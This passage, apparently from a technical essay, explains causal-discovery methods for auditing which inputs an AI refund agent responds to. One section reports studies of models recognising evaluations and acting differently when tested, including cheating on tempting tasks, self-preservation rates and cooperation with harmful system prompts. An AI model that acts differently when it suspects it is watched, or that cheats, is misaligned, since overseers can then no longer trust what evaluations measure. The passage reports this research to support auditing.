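| Other account | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Tone still agrees with the flag 80% of the time, and the agent still reads only the flag. The auditor, who can't see the flag, finds these refund rates:

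| | Damaged goods | Undamaged goods |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Angry messages | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Calm messages | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Damage and refunds are unrelated overall but related among customers with the same tone. An angry customer whose goods are undamaged probably has some other reason to be angry, such as an earlier lost parcel, and so probably has the flag. Under the simpler rule for finding parents, both damage and tone would count as parents here, although the agent reads neither.

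FCI deletes the edge between damage and refund, because they are independent with nothing held fixed. It then marks tone as a common effect:

damage ∘→ tone ←∘ refund

The arrowhead at tone on the second edge means that tone does not cause the refund. The refund comes later, so it cannot cause tone either. The edge therefore becomes tone ↔ refund, and the auditor can conclude that the two have a hidden common cause.

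In the original refund logs, damage and refund are dependent overall but independent among customers with the same tone, so FCI first returns damage ∘–∘ tone ∘–∘ refund. If the auditor specifies that tone can't cause damage, FCI returns tone → refund. A hidden common cause of tone and refund would have made damage and refund dependent among customers with the same tone, and they aren't.

Both conclusions depend on having damage in the log. With only tone and refund, FCI and time order give tone ∘→ refund for both agents. This is correct, but the auditor can't determine from it which agent responds to tone. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) cites a proof that FCI's output is correct with any number of hidden variables, if faithfulness holds and the test results are right, though many of the marks may be circles.

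### How well experiments fill the gaps

Experiments can replace some of the circles with arrowheads or tails. However, *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding every causal influence this way requires setting every variable in at least one experiment. Reiser (2022), in *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control*, combined observation with experiments on simulated systems with seven variables, two of them hidden. A program first observed each system for 50 time steps. It then set one variable at every fourth step to try to raise a target variable, and used the results to improve its causal graph.

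The program treated two variables as dependent if a test on the experimental data gave a p-value below 0.05, and as independent if the p-value was above 0.8. It drew no conclusion from values in between. Reiser reports these averages:

| Finding from experiments | Findings that were correct | True cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 97.22% | 6.18% |
| Dependence | 66.30% | 48% |

The program was nearly always right when it reported an independence, but it missed almost all of those that existed. One reason is that it required a p-value above 0.8, which a valid test gives only a fifth of the time when two variables are unrelated. The program also had no experimental data on variables it had never set.

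Reiser chose this threshold because it gave the best control of the target. If the program wrongly classified a variable as having no effect, it stopped setting that variable and so never corrected the mistake. An auditor who rules out an input too early has the same problem, so it makes sense to keep "undecided" as a separate verdict.

The program also deleted 45% of the correct arrows it had found by experiment, because tests on the observational data wrongly suggested independence. When an auditor has randomised an input, it seems better not to delete its arrows based on the logs. Despite these deletions, the experiments helped the program choose the best variable to set. It did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% without the experimental findings and 84.6% when Reiser gave it perfect ones.

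### When an edit changes several things

Randomisation protects the auditor only if the edit changes the intended variable and nothing else. Such an edit is easy to make to a yes-or-no field and much harder to make to text. If an auditor asks a language model to make an angry message calm, the new message may also be shorter, more formal or less specific about the damage.

Suppose an agent ignores tone but grants 95% of refund claims that quote an order number and 5% of those that don't. All the angry messages quote one. An auditor uses a language model to rewrite these messages in a calm tone, but the model also drops the order number from 30% of them. The refund rate falls from 0.95 to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. The auditor would report that tone has an effect of 0.27, although the missing order numbers caused the drop.

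*RATE* (2024), which studies models that score text during language model training, suggests rewriting the rewrites as a check. Here the auditor would have the calm messages made angry again. If the order numbers don't come back, the refund rate stays at 0.68 even though the original tone is back, which shows that the rewriting changed something besides tone. Comparing the calm version with the second angry version, both at 0.68, also gives the correct effect of tone, which is zero.

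The check can miss a feature that changes along with the tone. If the language model removes a threat of a bad review when it calms a message and adds one when it makes the message angry, the refund rate may return to its original value, and the auditor will attribute the threat's effect to tone. Reading a sample of the edits, or having a second model label all the listed variables before and after each edit, would help detect this.

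### Benchmarks for the effects of concepts in text

*CEBaB* (2022) was an early attempt to measure carefully how a concept in a text affects a model's output. Human annotators edited restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. Researchers could then compare the model's outputs on the original and edited reviews, and check whether explanation methods estimated the difference correctly. But the reviews were short and simple, and an annotator's edit is only a guess at how the review would have read if the concept had been different.

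*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotators with a program that generates text from a structural causal model. The program calculates each concept's value from its parents and random noise. It also picks a template, which sets the structure of the text, and a persona, which supplies details about the author. GPT-4o then writes the text from these at its least random setting. To change a concept, the program gives it a new value, recalculates everything downstream, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same noise, template and persona.

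There are three datasets, each with at least eight concepts and texts of over 300 words on average:

- interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of violence at work
- medical forum posts, from which it predicts a disease
- personal statements by job applicants, which it rates as, for example, weak, qualified or outstanding

Toker and colleagues use two measures to compare each method's estimates with the effects in the generated pairs. *Error distance* averages three measures of how far the estimated effects are from the true ones, so zero is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on an output. Guessing would score about 0.5. The averages over five models and three datasets were:

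| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder not tuned on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
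| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Instead of editing a text, matching methods find an existing one that is as similar as possible but has the new value of the concept, and compare the model's outputs on the two. The best matching method did much better on DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the task (0.16 and 0.88), than on GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). The GPT-4o figures are more relevant to an auditor of a language-model agent.

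On *LIBERTy*, rewriting by a language model ranked concepts no better than guessing, although it had beaten matching on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well on *CEBaB* because language models imitate human edits well and *CEBaB* used human edits as the correct answer. In *LIBERTy*, a rewrite has to reproduce the downstream changes that the causal model implies.

I don't think this result shows that auditors should stop using rewrites, because *LIBERTy* measures total effects. In the job data, gender influences the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing the gender may also change the education described in the text. An auditor who wants to measure the direct dependence on gender needs a statement with a different gender and the same education. Such a rewrite could be right for the audit and still score badly on the benchmark.

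Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model was to a change, by adding up the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities:

| | Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect in the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
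| Job: race | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Job: gender | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Job: age | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o mostly responded less to these demographic concepts than Qwen-2.5 did. Toker and colleagues believe that this reflects deliberate choices in the later stages of the models' training. It may also be because neither model had been exposed to the invented data, so neither could have learned its effects. GPT-4o, however, responded more strongly to race in the violence data than the causal model would justify.

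In the job data, race had a small effect on GPT-4o's ratings, but it was the third largest, after work experience and education. Neither the best matching method nor rewriting ranked race in the top three, so an auditor who relied on either to look for discrimination could have missed it.

### Agents that recognise a test

An auditor's experiments may also change whether the agent thinks it is being tested, a variable nobody has listed. Suppose the refund agent follows the damage field when it recognises a test and the customer's tone otherwise. If it always recognised the test, the auditor would measure an effect of 0.9 for damage and zero for tone, but with real customers the effects would be reversed. If it recognised 60% of the test claims, the measured effects would be 0.54 for damage and 0.36 for tone, which match neither its behaviour when it recognises a test nor its behaviour when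 it doesn't. Randomising more inputs would not help, because every claim in the experiment would still be part of a test.

Models are good at telling tests from real use. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing. Needham and colleagues (2025) found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues themselves found values from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models, with newer models scoring higher than older ones from the same company. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these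 judgements.

This measurement also has a hidden common cause, the model that wrote the conversation. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the ratings, and could change which model appeared best at recognising tests. Li and colleagues recommend comparing tests with real conversations written by the same family of models.

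These figures measure what models can do when asked. They don't show that models act on the distinction, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that such behaviour is possible. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do.

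Two experiments from November 2026 tested the effect by telling agents about the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, positive if the stated purpose was correct and negative if it was wrong.

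peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The results are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line also hints at the purpose of the test. Together they suggest that an auditor can't apply a standard correction, because an agent may behave either better or worse in a test than in real use.

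Other researchers have changed models' internal representations of being in a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening this representation in a Llama-based model lowered its measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Weakening it made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the test had little effect on the original result. Anthropic found that weakening the representation in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). But Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, this edit too may have changed more than intended, by removing a safeguard along with the awareness.

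How often an agent recognises a test is less important than how that recognition changes its behaviour, and an auditor who reports only the first leaves the second unknown. Anthropic's scoring found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

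### Making interventions realistic

The British AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the task makes an agent suspect it is being tested and cases where the environment does. If real users also set tasks that look like tests, the agent will be suspicious in real use too, and the results should carry over. An unrealistic environment, such as a fake order database, creates suspicion that real customers would not, so the auditor should focus on fixing the environment.

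Auditors can give the agent its real system prompt and tools, or start from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Both changes happened together, so realism alone may not explain the fall.

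Williams and colleagues cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. By three measures, the rate of test awareness in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a traditional set of difficult prompts.

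The auditor of the refund agent can do the same by replaying a real claim with one field edited. The edit should be as small as possible, because an odd combination of values or a stilted message could itself make the agent suspicious. The agent's tools also need to behave realistically. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate a coding agent's tools, a second model could usually pick out the simulated run. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the second model did no better than chance.

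Before making any edits, the auditor should resubmit a sample of real claims unchanged. If the original refund agent granted 95% of angry claims in the logs but grants 70% of the same claims in the audit, the test set-up has changed something the agent responds to. Williams and colleagues used this kind of check to trace their largest error. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it did so in 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked.

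## When a real dependence leaves no statistical trace

Even if an auditor records every input and edits only what they meant to edit, they may find no association between an action and one of its parents. Methods such as PC and GES rule this out by assuming faithfulness. That assumption is harder to defend for trained agents than for most other systems.

### Why training weakens the case for faithfulness

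The usual defence is that parameters drawn at random almost never cancel exactly. In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) credit the classic proofs of this to Spirtes and colleagues (1993), for linear models with normally distributed noise, and to Meek (1995), for variables that take finitely many values. Boeken and colleagues extend the argument to much wider classes of model. They show that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful distribution faithful, and that a faithful one stays faithful under small enough changes.

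One example is a window and a thermostat. Opening the window lets in cold air but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, and the two effects on the room's temperature cancel. Suppose an open window cools the room by 5 degrees, each unit of heating warms it by 2, and an agent controlling the heating adds b units when the window opens. The window's total effect is −5 + 2b, which is zero only if b = 2.5. If b were chosen at random, it would almost never equal 2.5. But if training rewards the agent for keeping the temperature steady, the squared error is smallest at b = 2.5, so training pushes b towards the one value that violates faithfulness. Training will usually stop slightly short of 2.5, but with limited data a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one.

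In this example the window and the heating remain strongly associated, so the auditor can still find the action's parent. Finding it is harder if the agent responds to the temperature itself, because successful control removes the correlation between the temperature and the action.

### A controller that is uncorrelated with its input

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller that adjusts its output O to keep a perceived variable P at a reference value R, despite a disturbance D:

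dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

In a heating system, O is the heating, P is the room temperature and D is the weather. The controller receives P and R but not D. Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100, let D vary smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second, and simulated 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds.

| Pair | Direct link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perceived variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
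| Disturbance and perceived variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No, only through the perceived variable | −0.999 |

In a run of this length, correlations smaller than about 0.05 can't be distinguished from zero, so PC would delete both edges to P and keep the edge between O and D. An auditor would conclude that the controller responds to the weather, which it can't observe, and ignores the thermometer.

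This does not depend on the particular value of k. Good control keeps P = O + D close to zero, so O is close to −D. Since R is zero, P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. Over a long run, any quantity that stays within fixed bounds has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because the integral of O × dO/dt is half the net change in O². More data of the same kind would not reveal the dependence. Better control also weakens the correlation between P and D. Here D varied 23.2 times as much as P, and their correlation was 0.043, which is 1/23.2.

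### Feedback in step-by-step logs

Most agents act in separate steps, and in that case the argument holds only partly. Suppose a heating agent reads the temperature error P once a minute and subtracts it from its previous output:

new output = old output − P

With P = old output + D, the new output is exactly −D. Its correlation with P depends on how similar the weather is from one minute to the next:

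| Correlation of D between successive minutes | Correlation of P and new output |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.07 |
| 0.90 | −0.22 |
| 0 | −0.71 |

In slowly changing weather, a log of a few hundred steps would usually show no significant association. But the auditor can hold the old output fixed, because it is part of the agent's memory and so counts as an input. The new output is then a linear function of P, with a correlation of −1, so the simpler rule for finding parents works here even though the raw correlation is close to zero.

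The log has to store the agent's memory and reading from the same step. Kennaway shows that sampling a varying quantity and its rate of change at intervals longer than the timescale of the variation removes all measurable dependence between them. An auditor has a similar problem if they keep only every hundredth reading and output and try to reconstruct the agent's memory from the previous row.

Experiments on a controlled variable can also mislead. Kennaway's example is a candle placed near a thermostat. The heating turns down to compensate, so the thermostat doesn't get warmer and the rest of the room gets colder. An auditor with access to the agent's inputs can avoid this by editing the thermometer reading for one step without changing the room. In Kennaway's simulation, changing the reading from 0 to 1 for a single step would change the output by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

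### Paths that cancel

Cancellation can also hide the input of an agent with no memory. Suppose a heating agent receives a target temperature X and the room temperature B. The room is usually near its target, and the agent heats in proportion to the shortfall:

B = X + noise₁

action = X − B + noise₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives action = noise₂ − noise₁. X cancels, so the target and the action are independent, even though raising the target by one degree with B held fixed raises the action by one unit. Kennaway found the same pattern in a controller of this type with a varying reference. Its output correlated at 0.034 with the reference and −0.041 with the perceived variable, but at 1.000 with the difference between them.

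PC would delete the edge between X and the action. Since the two become dependent once B is fixed, it would then draw X → B ← action. This graph implies exactly the independences in the data, so the logs give no evidence against it. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, call such cases undetectable for this reason. GES would also score this graph above the true one, because it fits equally well with one arrow fewer.

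Time order rules out that graph, because the agent read B before it acted. But an auditor who then runs FCI would get B ↔ action, the same kind of edge as for the hidden account flag, even though there is no hidden cause here. If a hidden cause explained the edge, editing B would not change the action. Here, raising B by one degree lowers the action by one unit, so the action depends on B.

Scoring every possible set of parents works well if the auditor specifies that the action comes last. If X and both noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1, then with 1,000 rows the BIC is 140 points better than with no parents when B is the only parent, and 340 points better than with no parents when X and B are both parents.

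The result of a single-variable experiment depends on when the auditor measures. If they raise the target by a degree and wait for the room to warm up, B rises too and the average action returns to its old level. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) calls this perfect adaptation and shows that discovery algorithms can point arrows the wrong way when they use data from systems that have settled. The auditor should record the first action after the change, or edit X while holding B fixed.

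Logs from a different building can also help. If its heating is weak and the room follows only half of each change in the target, then B = 0.5X + noise₁ and the target no longer cancels. *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (2026) reports a related result from simulations with 20 variables, where two triangles of variables in each graph were adjusted so that paths cancelled. The cancellations increased errors when the method used one dataset, but made little difference when it combined five or more.

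Sometimes the correlation vanishes but other statistical evidence of the dependence remains. Kugler and colleagues give an example that amounts to changing the agent's rule to 2X − B + noise₂, so that the action equals X − noise₁ + noise₂. If X and noise₁ have the same variance, B and the action are uncorrelated. Suppose X and noise₁ are each +1 or −1 at random. Then X − noise₁ is 0 when B is ±2, and ±2 when B is 0. The action therefore varies much more when B is 0, and a test that compares the spread would detect the dependence. If the variables were normally distributed, a test could detect the dependence only by holding X fixed.

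### Inputs that matter only in combination

An earlier variant of the refund agent responds to disagreement between tone and damage, a pattern that logicians call *exclusive-or*. Suppose the auditor runs an experiment in which half the goods are damaged and a fair coin sets the tone:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Undamaged | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average refund rate is 0.50 for either tone and 0.50 with or without damage. As on the shop's logs, PC would return no parents and a greedy search would stop before adding any, while scoring all four sets of inputs would identify both tone and damage as parents.

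A randomised experiment on tone alone would also show an average effect of zero, because tone has an effect of 0.9 in one direction for damaged goods and 0.9 in the other for undamaged goods. The leave-one-out test therefore checks each setting separately.

The effects cancel only because exactly half the goods are damaged. If 30% were damaged, the refund rate would be 0.68 for angry messages and 0.32 for calm ones. A fair coin is therefore a poor way to randomise inputs if the auditor plans to look only at averages. Giving each input a different probability, such as 0.3 for one and 0.6 for another, would make this kind of dependence visible in the averages, although analysing combinations of inputs is safer.

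With three inputs, even pairs can look irrelevant. In *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) study an output that usually equals 1 when an odd number of three fair coins show heads. Knowing how any two of the coins landed doesn't help predict the output, so the auditor has to compare all eight combinations of the three.

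### Backup inputs

Suppose another refund agent accepts either a photograph or a courier's report as proof of damage. It grants 95% of claims with at least one of them and 5% of claims with neither. If the auditor takes a claim that has both and deletes only the photograph or only the report, the refund rate stays at 95%. Someone who tests one deletion at a time would conclude that the agent ignores both.

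If the shop's form requires at least one kind of proof, every logged claim has the same refund rate, 0.95, so PC finds no dependence and the BIC selects no parents. If the logs include enough claims with no proof, both methods can find the two inputs.

Deleting both inputs at once lowers the refund rate to 0.05, which shows that at least one matters. With many possible backups, testing every combination of deletions requires a large number of settings. It is more efficient to remove all the candidates and then restore each one alone. With ten inputs, this takes 11 settings instead of 1,024, and it finds every input that is sufficient by itself.

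The reverse problem arises if an agent requires both kinds of proof. Adding either one to a claim that has neither then changes nothing, but removing either one from a complete claim lowers the refund rate to 0.05. It therefore makes sense to run both tests, though neither would reliably catch more complicated rules, such as one that requires any two of four documents.

### Inputs that are copies of each other

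Suppose a refund agent receives the value of an order twice, once from the order database and once in the header of the customer's message. The two always match in the logs. Here are four agents that treat low-value and high-value orders differently:

| Database | Header | Reads database | Reads header | Needs either to be low | Needs both to be low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
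| Low | High | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The logs contain only the top and bottom rows, where the four agents behave identically, so the logs can't distinguish them.

PC is especially misleading here because its output shows the refund depending on neither the header nor the database value. Once the database value is fixed, the header adds no information about the refund, so PC deletes the edge from the header. It also deletes the edge from the database, because the database value adds no information once the header is fixed. The rule that holds all the other inputs fixed fails in the same way. The BIC gives a tie, as it did for tone and damage, so software that prints only one winner will choose it arbitrarily.

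Editing one copy is enough to distinguish the first two agents, but the auditor has to run both middle rows to identify all four. An agent may also treat a mismatch as a sign of fraud, and so respond to the edit for a reason that never arises in normal use. If it refuses whenever the values differ, it will look like the last agent in the table on low-value orders. It will also refuse some claims that the last agent would refuse anyway, so the refusals alone can't separate the two. It may help to read the agent's explanations for its refusals and to check whether it asks for verification.

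### Dependences that are almost hidden

A finite sample can't distinguish a zero correlation from a very small one. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) therefore studies a stricter condition called *strong faithfulness*. It requires every partial correlation (the correlation between two variables with others held fixed) to have an absolute value above some threshold λ, unless the graph forces it to be zero.

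The simulation used random linear models with ten variables, each connected to two others on average, with the strength of each arrow drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The table shows how many models violated the condition. The last column gives 7.85/λ², the approximate number of independent rows of data needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size λ at the 5% level.

| Threshold λ | Models that violate strong faithfulness | Rows needed |
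|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 780 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | 78,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 7.8 million |

Even with 7.8 million rows, about 70% of these models would have at least one real dependence that a test could easily miss. PC doesn't run every possible test, but the proportions were only slightly lower when Uhler and colleagues counted only correlations between directly connected variables, with limited sets of others held fixed. Strong effects make a miss less likely if the graph has few alternative routes between variables, but they can still nearly cancel if it has many.

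These proportions depend on the uniform distribution, which may not resemble the distribution of parameters that training produces. But near-violations arise even when nothing favors cancellation, so they are a reason to distrust a missing edge in any system.

Small samples can hide combined effects too. Lee and colleagues tested the grow-shrink algorithm on an output that usually equals 1 when exactly one of three inputs is 1. Although this model is faithful, the algorithm found only 28% of the relevant variables with 100 rows of data. With 1,000 rows, it found all of them.

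The auditor of a single action is in a much better position because, as Uhler and colleagues also point out, only the strength of each arrow needs testing when the time order is known. With nine inputs and strengths drawn as above, the chance that at least one is below 0.01 is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. Any dependence missed for this reason would also be weak. However, separating the effects of inputs that nearly duplicate each other still takes far more data, about 50 times as many rows for two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 as for two uncorrelated inputs.

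### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

Several methods replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption. One splits it into two parts. *Adjacency-faithfulness* is the assumption that directly connected variables stay dependent whatever else is held fixed. *Orientation-faithfulness* covers the patterns that algorithms use to choose the directions of arrows. According to *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022), if the first part holds, any violation of the second can be detected from the data. The conservative version of PC, described in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012), uses this fact to mark ambiguous patterns instead of assigning them a direction, which leaves the graph less complete. This method would not help with the examples above, because in each of them a variable directly connected to the action appears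 independent of it in at least one test.

Marx and colleagues weaken adjacency-faithfulness. Under their assumption, a direct connection may be detectable only when the algorithm also considers a third variable, so the assumption covers exclusive-or. Their version of grow-shrink tests pairs of inputs as well as single inputs, which adds 190 pairs when there are 20 inputs. In an isolated exclusive-or, the data don't determine which of the three variables is the effect, but an auditor already knows it is the action.

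Lee and colleagues extend the idea to larger groups. With 100 rows from the three-coin example, their method identified the relevant variables perfectly when it considered two further variables at a time, while grow-shrink almost always failed. On 5,000 rows from Barley, a harder benchmark, their method took 336 seconds with two further variables, compared with 58 seconds with one and about one second for most older methods. Its accuracy also fell, from 0.52 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because there was too little data for the larger tests.

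Another option is *frugality*, which means choosing the graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. Marx and colleagues note that this can require searching every order of the variables, and ten variables have 3,628,800 orders. Frugality also gives the wrong answer for the heating agent unless the auditor specifies the time order, because X → B ← action has fewer arrows than the true graph.

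For a single action, relying on time order and minimality, as Pearl's theorem does, is usually better than any of these. This handles cancellation and exclusive-or without a special search, provided the data include every combination of inputs. The auditor should also not hold fixed anything that happens after the action. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which a false independence appears only when a test holds a downstream variable fixed. The paper's algorithm recovers the right graph because it never runs that test.

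Assumptions about the logs can't recover a distinction that the logs don't contain, such as whether the agent uses an input or its copy. The table lists the signs that suggest each problem and the experiments or data that can resolve it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The action follows something the agent can't observe, but not its own reading | Feedback control | Record the agent's memory at each step, or edit the reading for one step |
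| An input and the action are unrelated until another input is held fixed | Cancelling paths, or a hidden common cause | Edit each input while holding the other fixed |
| The action responds to a change and then returns to normal | Adaptation | Record the first actions after the change |
| No input matters on average, but the agent usually repeats its decision on identical cases | Exclusive-or, or a missing input | Vary the inputs jointly and compare every combination |
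| Deleting any one input changes nothing, but deleting several does | Backup inputs | Remove all the candidates, then restore them one at a time |
| Two inputs each predict the action, but neither does once the other is fixed | Copied inputs | Make the copies disagree in both directions |
| An edge appears only when the sample grows | A weak or nearly cancelled dependence | Randomise the input and report the smallest effect the test could detect |

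## Choosing the next intervention and counting how many are needed

Most ways to reveal a hidden dependence are experiments, such as making copied inputs disagree or restoring backup inputs one at a time. If each run of the agent takes a day, the auditor needs to know which experiment to do next and roughly how many the audit will require.

### Expected information gain

Suppose that in the shop's logs, every claim marked "damaged" has an angry tone and no other claim does. The logs then fit two hypotheses equally well, that the agent reads the damage field or that it reads the tone. Under the first hypothesis, the agent grants 95% of claims marked "damaged" and 5% of the rest, and under the second, it grants angry claims and the rest at those same rates. The auditor gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

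*Entropy* measures the auditor's remaining uncertainty in bits:

H = −sum over hypotheses of p × log₂ p

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the current entropy minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

gain = H(now) − sum over results of P(result) × H(after that result)

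| Claim submitted | Refund rate if it reads damage | Refund rate if it reads tone | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, calm | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 bits |
| Undamaged, angry | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 bits |
| Damaged, angry | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Undamaged, calm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

For the damaged, calm claim, a refund and a refusal are equally likely. After either result, one hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. The gain is therefore 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If the auditor sets both inputs to "yes", the two hypotheses predict the same refund rate, so the gain is zero.

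The gain also depends on how strongly the agent responds. With refund rates of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, one run would yield only 0.03 bits.

Running the same experiment again usually yields less. A second damaged, calm claim has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, because the first has probably pointed to the right answer. The auditor can use this drop to decide when to switch to a different experiment. In the earlier example of an order value that reaches the agent twice, four rules were possible, so the initial entropy is 2 bits. Submitting a low database value with a high header value gains 0.71 bits. Repeating that claim would gain 0.17, but submitting a high database value with a low header value would gain another 0.71.

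The same calculation works for any number of graphs. For each possible experiment, a program works out the results that each graph predicts, weights them by the graphs' current probabilities and calculates the expected gain. The auditor runs the experiment with the highest expected gain, updates the probabilities and repeats. Gamella and Heinze-Deml describe this as the usual Bayesian approach. They note that it requires exact knowledge of what each intervention does, and that even small graphs require approximation.

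An auditor who wants only the action's parents should calculate the entropy over sets of parents instead of over whole graphs. Otherwise the program may use runs to determine the arrows among the inputs.

Calculating the gain of one run at a time can also fail. Suppose the auditor has no logs and considers every refund rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Whatever the parents are, the first run has a 50% chance of ending in a refund, so every claim has an expected gain of zero. A batch of 200 runs over several kinds of claim would still be very informative, so the auditor should compare the expected gains of batches instead of single runs.

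### Active invariant causal prediction

Gamella and Heinze-Deml's own method builds on invariant causal prediction instead of assigning probabilities to graphs. Invariant causal prediction returns the inputs that belong to every set that passes an invariance test. After each experiment, their method repeats the test and uses the list of passing sets to choose which input to intervene on next. It never has to retest a set that failed, because adding an environment can't make a changing distribution invariant.

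The choice relies on *stable sets*. A set of inputs is stable if holding it fixed blocks every route through which the experiments so far could be associated with the action. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove two useful facts about such sets:

- The empty set is stable exactly when no experiment has set anything upstream of the action.
- Every variable upstream of the action belongs to at least half of the stable sets. This is because adding such a variable to a stable set always produces another stable set.

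Suppose an agent bases refunds on damage and ignores tone, and the auditor makes 80% of messages angry regardless of damage. The empty set, damage alone, and damage with tone are all stable. Tone alone is unstable because the refund rate for angry messages falls from 0.86 in the logs to 0.50 in the experiment. Tone belongs to only one of the three stable sets, so it cannot be upstream of the refund.

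The method can combine three ways of narrowing the choice:

- *Markov*: set only inputs that a regression on the logs selects as relevant.
- *Empty set*: if setting an input leaves the action's overall distribution unchanged, never set that input again.
- *Ratio*: for the current round, skip any input that belongs to fewer than half of the passing sets.

It then picks at random from the inputs that remain, leaving out parents it has already identified.

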